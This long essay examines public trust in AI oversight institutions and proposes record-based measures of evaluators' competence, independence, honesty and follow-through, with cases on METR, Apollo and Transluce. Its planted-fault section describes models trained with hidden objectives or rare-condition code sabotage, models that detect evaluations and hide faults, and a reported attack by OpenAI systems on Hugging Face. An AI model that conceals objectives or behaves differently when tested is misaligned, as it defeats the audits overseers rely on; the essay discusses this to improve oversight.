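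The most useful cases are policy changes under the same president, because the party in power stays constant. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI systems for national-security risks before release. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77% supported the plan and 13% opposed it. This could mean that Republicans like testing or that they like Trump. The preceding question, about terrorists and hostile governments misusing AI, may also have raised support.

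An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would describe the same plan to Democrats and Republicans and mention Trump to a random half of each group. If his name made no difference, people would be judging the plan. If his name raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, the size of the change would measure how much they were responding to him.

The evidence so far suggests that both policy and party matter. Policy alone does not easily explain the Republicans' gain or the split over companies. But a third of Republicans criticise the administration, so party loyalty is probably not the only cause either. One change of president is too little evidence to say how much of the 29 points is due to each.

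This uncertainty matters less than it might seem for judging an oversight institution, because even an entirely reasonable shift would mostly be a response to the president's policy. An institute could run the same tests with the same skill in 2024 and 2026 and still see trust in it fall by 20 points among one party's supporters. That fall could be a reasonable response to the government while providing very little evidence about the institute.

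### Where the comparison with elections is weak

An election has a correct count that officials can check by hand, but AI oversight has no equivalent. If a regulator allows a model's release and nothing goes wrong, the regulator may have judged the risks well or been lucky. This makes it much harder to show that a change in trust in AI regulators was a mistake.

The motives differ too. No one has yet lost power because of an AI institute's test results, so people have no defeat to explain away. That leaves their feelings about the president and what they hear from politicians they follow.

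It is also less clear what people are being asked about. Voters asked about the vote count know roughly what that is, but "the government" could mean the president, Congress or an agency, and Trump has encouraged people to think of the president. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, as EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports. People who accept this are in effect judging Trump when they are asked about the government's ability to regulate AI.

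Most people also know little about what oversight bodies do. In February 2026, 96% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, but that does not mean they had heard of the federal testing centre. When Pew asked about the government's ability to regulate AI, only 7% said they were not sure, compared with 16% when it asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. People are unlikely to know more about federal regulation than about the pace of AI, so they probably based their answers about regulation on their opinion of the government, much as people do with institutions they have never heard of.

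Party may matter more as AI becomes a bigger political issue. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Many people still trust neither party to handle AI, so they have no clear side to follow. If one party makes AI regulation its cause, the gap in trust between the parties' supporters could become much wider than it was in 2026.

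## What happens when trust becomes a target

A government that misreads a trust survey may praise or blame an oversight body for things the body didn't do. If the government also tells the body to raise the figure, and budgets or careers depend on the result, the body will behave differently. The head of an AI regulator can't control which party wins the next election, but she can decide how many inspectors and how many press officers to hire.

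### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to disappear "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). For example, a central bank may notice that one kind of deposit rises and falls with spending, and try to control spending by limiting those deposits. Banks then invent a new kind of asset that the limit doesn't cover, and the deposits no longer rise and fall with spending. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later shortened Goodhart's law to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

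Steele stresses that a pattern covered by the law may be real rather than a coincidence, but it depends on the institutions that existed when people collected the data. Norris, for example, found that citizens of open societies trust well-run governments more. That link may be real, but it might not hold in a country where agencies win larger budgets by raising their trust scores.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, now known as Campbell's law, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the Vietnam War, where the US military measured progress by counting enemy bodies, which gave soldiers a reason to produce bodies.

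Under Goodhart's law, the trust figure would become useless once it became a target. That would be a nuisance, but ministers could ignore the figure. Under Campbell's law, the oversight itself would also get worse, which is more serious because it could leave dangerous AI models in use.

### Why effort leaves the unmeasured task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how this happens even if nobody cheats. They start from a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed wage.

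In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer sees a noisy measure of each and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate for each measure, α₁ and α₂. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the work. Since C depends only on total effort, moving an hour from task 1 to task 2 costs the worker nothing and gains α₂ − α₁. If the employer can't measure task 1, then α₁ is zero, and any bonus at all on task 2 draws effort away from task 1.

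With a fixed wage, both bonus rates are zero and the worker has no reason to neglect either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this can be the best contract even when task 2 is easy to measure and the worker responds strongly to pay. A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption for most public inspectors.

Noise is a separate problem. A bonus makes the worker's income depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation for that. With one rewarded measure, the cost is

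½ × r × α² × σ²

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. For a trust score, much of the noise is politics. An agency head whose pay or budget followed the score would have a good or bad year depending on who won the presidency.

### A regulator with 100 hours

Suppose a regulator has 100 staff hours a week to divide between inspection (h) and publicity (p). Inspection finds 5√h faults, so each extra hour finds fewer than the one before. Both activities raise trust, but the same number of hours raises it twice as much when staff spend them on publicity:

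trust = 40 + √h + 2√p

The regulator starts with 80 hours of inspection and 20 of publicity. At that split, another hour of publicity adds about 0.22 points of trust and another hour of inspection about 0.06. If a minister then tells the regulator to maximise trust, it should move hours from inspection to publicity until the two gains are equal, which happens at 20 hours of inspection and 80 of publicity.

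| | Inspection | Publicity | Faults found | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 80 hours | 20 hours | 45 | 58% |
| After the target | 20 hours | 80 hours | 22 | 62% |

In this invented example, trust rises by more than 4 points while the regulator finds half as many faults. The example favors using trust as a target, because it assumes that inspection raises trust. If each published fault instead lowered trust by a tenth of a point, and inspection had no other effect on trust, a regulator trying to maximize trust would do no inspections.

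One remedy is to reward inspection too, which requires a good measure of it. Without one, the model implies that rewards for trust should be weaker or absent. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A regulator could judge only its press officers by trust and give their office a fixed 20 hours, so they could not take time from the inspectors. The press officers would still have a reason to argue against publishing embarrassing findings, so someone else would have to control publication.

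The model assumes that people respond to the reward. Many inspectors care about finding faults, and professional pride would slow the drift towards publicity. But the pressure doesn't have to work on each inspector, because a minister who funds trusted agencies and cuts distrusted ones has much the same effect over several budgets.

### Bad news from a good inspector

Publishing a fault should affect trust in the product and trust in the inspector differently. Suppose someone thinks a testing institute is equally likely to be strong, catching 90% of serious faults, or weak, catching 30%. Half of new AI models have such a fault, and there are no false alarms. If the institute reports a fault, Bayes' rule gives

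P(strong | fault reported) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

If it reports nothing, the probability is

P(strong | nothing reported) = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85) ≈ 39%

When an institute finds a fault in a model, a careful reader should trust the model less and the institute more. But a survey question about confidence in "AI regulation" doesn't separate trust in the model from trust in the institute. Someone who has just read about a dangerous model may well answer that things are out of control, whereas if the institute finds nothing for a year, it looks as if there were no problems.

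Some evidence suggests that disclosure lowers trust. In Britain, requiring detailed annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments apparently increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies, according to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Kanter and colleagues found in 2019 that a US law requiring drug companies to publish their payments to doctors reduced trust both in doctors who had taken payments and in those who had not. Neither case was a randomised experiment, so other events may have played a part. Still, the American result suggests that honest institutions can lose trust when disclosure exposes problems elsewhere in their field.

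Experiments on government use of AI give more mixed results. Laux and colleagues describe one by Kennedy and colleagues in which people weighed advice from algorithms on geopolitical forecasts and on whether offenders would commit new crimes. Making the algorithm more transparent had no strong effect on trust. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki on nursing care plans, more respondents trusted a plan made with AI when they heard that a human was still involved in the decision. Explaining why the government was using AI made little difference.

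Other evidence suggests that openness about checking helps build trust. *Trustworthy Public Communication* (Smillie and Scharfbillig, 2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites new research in which trust rose when people's attention was drawn to bodies that hold governments to account, such as ombudspersons and courts of auditors. In the election-audit experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, people preferred counties that posted their audit results, though the number of errors made no consistent difference.

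These results are compatible if people like to hear that a safeguard exists but don't like to hear what it found. An institution could then raise its trust score by advertising its inspections and saying little about the results. It might not even need the inspections to work. Laux and colleagues point out that people may trust a system more because a human is involved, even if that human has almost no influence on the decision. This worry is realistic because human overseers are often unreliable and may lack competence or have harmful incentives (Laux 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*).

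AI companies have a similar reason to stay quiet. A company that documents a weakness gives useful material to regulators, rivals and anyone who wants to sue it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that voluntary disclosure therefore can't establish which companies deserve trust, and proposes independent certification instead. Certification would help only if the certifiers did not face the same incentive. A certifier that publishes many failures may look worse to the public than one that passes every company, and it may also lose customers.

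### The FAA before the 737 MAX crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an excellent reputation when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Aviation authorities in other countries routinely relied on its approvals, and European regulators accepted the MAX later the same month. The safety record supported this confidence, since no accident on a US passenger airline killed a passenger from February 2009 until April 2018. In October 2018 Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to leave more of its certification work to manufacturers.

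Later that month, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The evidence of weak checking comes mainly from a September 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Some of them knew that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, although the safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

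After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

This is a clear case of a regulator being highly regarded while its checking was weak, but the FAA's high reputation was among governments and other regulators. The case doesn't show what the American public thought of the FAA. The regulators' trust is more worrying than public trust in one respect, because they had the expertise to look further but mostly relied on the FAA's reputation.

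Trust in the FAA probably did harm by giving other governments and Congress less reason to check its work. They drew reassurance from its accident record, which reflected decades of earlier work and couldn't show that the approval of one new plane had gone badly. There isn't good evidence that the FAA neglected inspection in order to seem trustworthy. The committee instead emphasised delegation, commercial pressure and Boeing's influence.

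### Objections to maximising trust

Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, criticise research that looks for ways to raise citizens' trust in AI without asking whether the systems deserve it. They call the likely result "manufactured trust". In *Worthy of Trust?* (Maggetti and Busuioc, 2025), a conference panel outline, they describe this as inflated trust that doesn't reflect how well the systems work. They accept that unconditional distrust can damage government, but think that fair and accountable use of AI requires some "healthy skepticism". Their subject is AI in public services, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a regulator, because people who trust a regulator too much may also stop checking the systems it has approved.

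In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further in defending distrust. They argue that people may have good reason to distrust even a well-designed system if the organisation using it has interests opposed to theirs.

Scepticism may not reduce trust in institutions much. *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, which uses data from nine countries and three sectors, reports that people can have high trust and high distrust at the same time, and that the two are only weakly opposed. This makes sense if distrust includes vigilance and is not just the absence of trust. A citizen can think well of a regulator and still want someone to audit it. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik call a similar attitude "watchful trust" in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*.

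Laux and colleagues object to the way the European Union defines trustworthiness. The Commission wanted more people to use AI, and in 2020 it named lack of trust as a main obstacle. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act then treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and left many of those judgements to the companies selling the systems. Laux and colleagues think this confuses trustworthiness, which an institution has to keep demonstrating, with an expert's judgement of risk made before a product goes on sale. A "trustworthy" label could raise trust without providing any of that continuing evidence.

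They also worry about notified bodies, the outside assessors that check some high-risk systems. Under the proposal, developers would pay these assessors and could apparently choose which one to use. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the law requires it to be impartial.

Part of this criticism concerns a draft of the Act. The Digital Constitutionalist's *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that the Act, as passed in 2024, aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for people's trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which the risk categories divide the work of judging AI so that ordinary people can rely on a certification mark that regulators oversee. This is a reasonable defence of having a mark, since nobody can inspect every system personally, but relying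 on one makes the quality of the certifiers even more important.

### The case for promoting trust

Smillie and Scharfbillig tell government communicators to make building public trust their primary goal, but to do it by "being trustworthy at all times". They also warn against credulous trust and say that mistrust of a failing administration is legitimate. In effect, their advice makes honesty a limit on how communicators may pursue trust. The advice comes from the Joint Research Centre and does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

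Their limit rules out lying, and they also tell communicators not to hide information or present it selectively. This advice is less helpful with the regulator that moves 60 hours from inspection to publicity, because every press release might be complete and true. Communicators usually don't set inspection budgets, so the advice may suit them well and still be a poor objective for the whole agency.

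Knowles and Richards make the strongest case for promoting public trust in AI. Since people can't refuse AI the way they can stop buying a product, their distrust puts little pressure on companies unless a public authority acts on it. Knowles and Richards think this distrust is a reasonable response to missing rules and weak enforcement, and that fixing both is the way to reduce it.

They think people need to know only that qualified auditors have the documents to examine a system and the authority to act on what they find. They would not rely on teaching the public how AI works, and they think such explanations could even reduce trust by implying that each person has to judge the technology alone. Regulators should also decide individual cases openly, so that earlier decisions become precedents for what counts as trustworthy.

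All this has to be visible. Knowles and Richards want authorities to announce when they have found a harmful system and stopped its use, and they warn that hiding such cases can lose the public's trust. They also reject the idea that experts could make AI trustworthy while ignoring what the public believes. An authority that has to satisfy the public must define trustworthiness in terms of the public's concerns and show that it enforces the definition. Knowles and Richards write that seeking to earn trust "forces one to become more trustworthy".

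This would be a good answer to Campbell's law if publicity only worked when there was real enforcement to publicise. The regulator's trust score would then depend on both activities together, for example

trust = 40 + 0.4√(h × p)

With no inspection, even 100 hours of publicity would add nothing to trust. Trust is now highest when the regulator spends 50 hours on inspection and 50 on publicity, and it then finds 35 faults, compared with 22 in the original example. A trust target would do much less damage, though the regulator would still find fewer faults than the 45 it found before the target.

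*Regulation and Trust* (2026), which introduces a collection of studies, reports that regulation and trust often complement or reinforce each other. This lends some support to Knowles and Richards, whose paper proposes a theory but doesn't test it. But although enforcement may have to look real to earn trust, people often cannot tell whether it is real. People in the audit experiment rewarded the publication of results without consistently rewarding better results, and the FAA kept its reputation while its checks were failing.

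The two sides agree on a good deal despite their different slogans. Neither wants people to trust an institution that has not earned it, and neither thinks companies should be the only judges of their own products. Laux and colleagues want impartial, accountable intermediaries, similar to the external auditors that Knowles and Richards describe. Both sides would want a regulator that found a dangerous model to say so publicly.

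Knowles and Richards are more likely to disagree with Busuioc and Maggetti if trust then falls. Knowles and Richards would expect trust to recover as people saw the authorities deal with the model, and would treat a lasting fall as a sign that the enforcement system was still inadequate. For Busuioc and Maggetti, lower trust could be the right result if people had trusted AI too much.

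## Measuring whether an AI oversight institution deserves trust

A hand recount can show how well officials counted an election, whatever voters think of them. AI oversight has no single check like that, but an institution's work leaves records, and outsiders can test that work. The measures in this section cover competence, independence, honesty and follow-through, and none requires an opinion poll. Independence is not on O'Neill's list of competence, honesty and reliability, since a dependent inspector can still be honest. Independence matters because it affects whether that honesty is likely to last when a finding would cost someone a lot of money.

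| Head | What to record | Who records it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of known faults found, and false alarms | An outside tester who planted the faults | Get warning of the tests, or flag everything |
| Competence | Days from a fault's appearance to its discovery | The tester, or a regulator using incident reports | Leave out faults that nobody found |
| Competence | Agreement when another team repeats the test | The other team, working blind | Share results beforehand |
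| Independence | Share of income from inspected companies, including free services | A financial auditor | Accept favours that have no price |
| Independence | Who appoints and removes the leaders, and how many leave early | Parliament or an audit office | Press people to resign |
| Independence | Vetoes, redactions and delays | The institution, with a full copy to a third party | Write drafts so mild that nobody needs a veto |
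| Honesty | Share of assessments begun that reach the public | The keeper of a public register | Drop awkward work before registering it |
| Honesty | Errors corrected, and how quickly | Anyone who reports an error, in a public log | Change pages silently |
| Honesty | Accuracy of past forecasts | An outside scorer | Forecast only easy things |
| Follow-through | Share of recommendations that developers carry out | A team that tests again | Recommend what developers already planned |

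### Competence

A list of faults found has no denominator. An institute that reports nine dangerous faults in a model may have found nearly all of them or very few. One way to estimate the total is to have two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results. Suppose team A finds 12 faults, team B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. A found 8 of B's 10 faults, so it seems to find about 80% of what is there, which puts the total at

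12 × 10 / 8 = 15 faults

Ecologists estimate fish populations by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in a later catch. By the same method, the two teams' 14 different faults suggest that about one remains unfound. The estimate assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier than average for the other team to find. In practice, some faults are harder for everyone, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Using different methods can reduce this error.

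If the teams give only a pass or a fail, simple agreement can be misleading. Two teams that each pass 90% of models at random will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, they have achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

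The average time to find a fault can mislead in a similar way, since it can look good only because it leaves out the faults that were never found. Suppose an inspector finds three of five faults, after two, three and four days, and never finds the others. The average for the faults found is three days. The median over all five is four days, if the missed faults are ranked as taking longest. If the inspector had missed one more fault, there would be no median to report.

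Results also depend on what the inspector can see. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning seems right. Anyone who reports a detection rate should therefore say which stage of development it covers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

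### Planted-fault tests

In a planted-fault test, someone hides known faults among an inspector's ordinary work and counts how many the inspector finds. A well-known example is from US airports. In 2015 ABC News reported, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that government investigators posing as passengers had tried 70 times to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through security and had succeeded 67 times. In one case, an investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

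Ordinary passengers could not have discovered this. They see the queues and the manners of the staff, but someone carrying nothing dangerous cannot tell good screening from bad. The investigators could judge the screening without being better at it than the screeners, because they knew what was in the bag.

Screening detected 3 of 70 attempts, or about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%, so 70 attempts were enough to show that the screening was bad. But the investigators knew the procedures and their weaknesses, so the detection rate against a clumsier attacker was probably higher.

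It takes many more tests to show that an inspector is good. Suppose an AI testing institute finds 17 of 20 planted faults, or 85%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%. At the lower limit, a score of 17 or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, a score of 17 or worse would be equally rare. An institute that misses more than a third of faults, or one that misses very few, could plausibly get this result.

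A perfect score leaves doubt too. If m is the true miss rate, the chance of finding all 20 faults is (1 − m)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

An inspector who misses one fault in seven will still get a perfect score about one time in 20. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, the inspector would have to find 59 faults out of 59, and to bring it down to 1%, 299 out of 299.

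Comparing institutes also requires a large number of faults. If one institute finds 17 of 20 faults and another finds 14, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 120 faults per institute, so a ranking based on 20 would mostly reflect chance.

These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Suppose the 20 faults are really five kinds with four examples of each, and an inspector who finds one example is likely to find the rest. If the correlation within each kind is 0.5, the 20 faults carry about as much information as

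20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8

independent ones. A score of 7 out of 8 has an interval of 47% to almost 100%, which is nearly useless. Testers should plant many different faults before they plant many copies.

They should also include clean models. An inspector who flags everything finds all 20 faults, and only the false alarms give the trick away.

To test AI evaluators, a tester can train a model to have a hidden fault, such as sabotaging code under rare conditions, and see whether they find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. The result is encouraging, but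 with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a routine inspector would not know.

Covert tests are hard to keep secret. In 2006 an email from a US transportation security official warned airport staff about possible covert tests and described the testers. With AI, the model may notice the test too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. If a model hid a planted fault during every test, a good inspector would look incompetent.

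Methods for keeping tests secret are improving. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety benchmark with reserve sets of questions, and an arrangement that prevents Google from seeing the evaluator's test prompts. These methods stop developers from preparing for a test. To test the evaluators themselves with planted faults, an outside body, such as a national audit office with technical help, would have to choose the faults and pick the dates at random.

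### Independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reasonable starting definition of independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a California nonprofit, does fairly well on financial independence. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. Publishing what those tokens would have cost, as a share of METR's budget, would let outsiders judge how much METR would lose if a company stopped providing them.

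The prospect of future money can affect an assessor's independence as much as current income does. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign. Still, an assessor that a company might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and that incentive would not appear in last year's accounts.

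The important facts about a public body include who can remove its head and on what grounds. A fixed term protects a regulator only if ministers let people finish it, so the record should also include how many heads leave early. For company vetoes and redactions, the record should likewise include both what the terms allow a company to remove from a report and a log of what it removed.

### Honesty

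People can only judge whether an institution publishes bad news if they know how many assessments it began. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which a company could withdraw without a public announcement. METR sent the companies drafts for their information, not their approval, which is a point in its favour. But because companies can withdraw quietly, a reader of such a report can't tell whether one with worse results dropped out. Medicine has the same problem with unpublished drug trials, and the usual remedy is a public register that lists each trial before it starts.

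How an institution handles its own mistakes also helps show whether it deserves trust. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, at one point through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Counting admitted errors would penalise METR for this disclosure, so it is better to measure what share of the errors found by others an institution corrects, and how long it takes.

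Forecasts are harder to fake because events settle them. If f is the probability that an evaluator gives to an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is the average of (f − o)². Lower is better. An evaluator who gives 80% to ten events, eight of which happen, scores

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Evaluators can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so an outsider should choose the questions and compare several forecasters on the same list.

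### Follow-through

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, measures the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out within four years. AI evaluators could measure the same share over months instead of years. They should give more weight to recommendations that demand more of the developer, because a developer can easily agree to minor changes such as renaming a section of a report.

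In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from models that automate research. METR then published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. The reviews document the change in the company's argument well, but confirming whether the company changed how it trains or guards its models would require a separate check.

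Low follow-through isn't always the institution's fault. An evaluator with no legal power may find every flaw and report it honestly, and the developer may still ignore the report. The figure is therefore best read as a measure of the whole oversight arrangement.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company cannot veto METR's risk analyses. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

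METR's first major publication after the announcement examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews, which is a small effort for such a large question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also disclosed that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models in the benchmark calculation, and offered two explanations. Publishing an awkward alternative estimate like this should raise an institution's score on a measure of honesty.

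The redactions were less reassuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the redactions are hard to call narrow. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Part of the work came before the October announcement, so later reports may follow a different pattern.

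Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Still, it shows that written terms can be a poor predictor of what readers get to see.

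A British parliamentary committee later asked Anthropic for the missing material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason may be sound, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could do real harm, but it does not explain why no outside body, such as the AI Security Institute, could examine the evidence in confidence.

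Access let METR catch something that the public could not have. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the unpublished version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

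### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

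The table scores Transluce's and METR's terms at Anthropic. A 2 means the published terms secure the point, a 1 means they secure part of it, and a 0 means they leave it to the company. "Practice" marks points that no document could establish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2: similar to an employee's | 1: limited scope, and OpenAI rules on requests for more |
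| Security of access | 0: Anthropic can end it | 0: six weeks, with a longer assessment intended but not settled |
| Money | 1: no payment, but free tokens | 1: no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control of publication | 2: no veto | 1: editorial control, except on internal-only models |
| Redaction | 1: Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose it | 1: OpenAI can request it, and Transluce can disclose its effect |
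| Detection rate, speed and repeatability | Practice | Practice |
| Corrections and accurate forecasts | Practice | Practice |
| Changes by the developer | Practice | Practice |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake. METR would lead 6 to 4, but a strong right to publish is of little use if the company can end the access needed to produce findings. The ban on results about internal-only models is also more serious than a single point suggests, because some of the worst problems arise before release.

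Transluce's terms are better in one respect. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see what was redacted. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, and the public will learn what its members read only if they choose to disclose it.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is valuable, but an outsider would need to see the redacted passage to know whether OpenAI had followed it. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If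 OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Other researchers were unimpressed because OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees helps evaluators learn what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

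Goodfire should probably have a separate score, because giving a company useful technical help is different from overseeing it, though there is nothing wrong with such help. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for the company.

### Reporting and audit duties in state law

Three American states are starting to require some of these records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier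 AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

Both reporting deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of the incident. A company that takes six months to notice a problem and two days to report it has met the deadline, so regulators should also record when the incident began. They should expect the number of reports to rise at first. As with corrections, a company that reports nothing may be safe, or it may not be looking for incidents.

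The laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose in California. Inspectors can hold a company to its framework, but the framework is the company's own account of its procedures. It fits what Papakonstantinou and colleagues call responsible AI, which concerns internal process, and does not provide independently verified outcomes.

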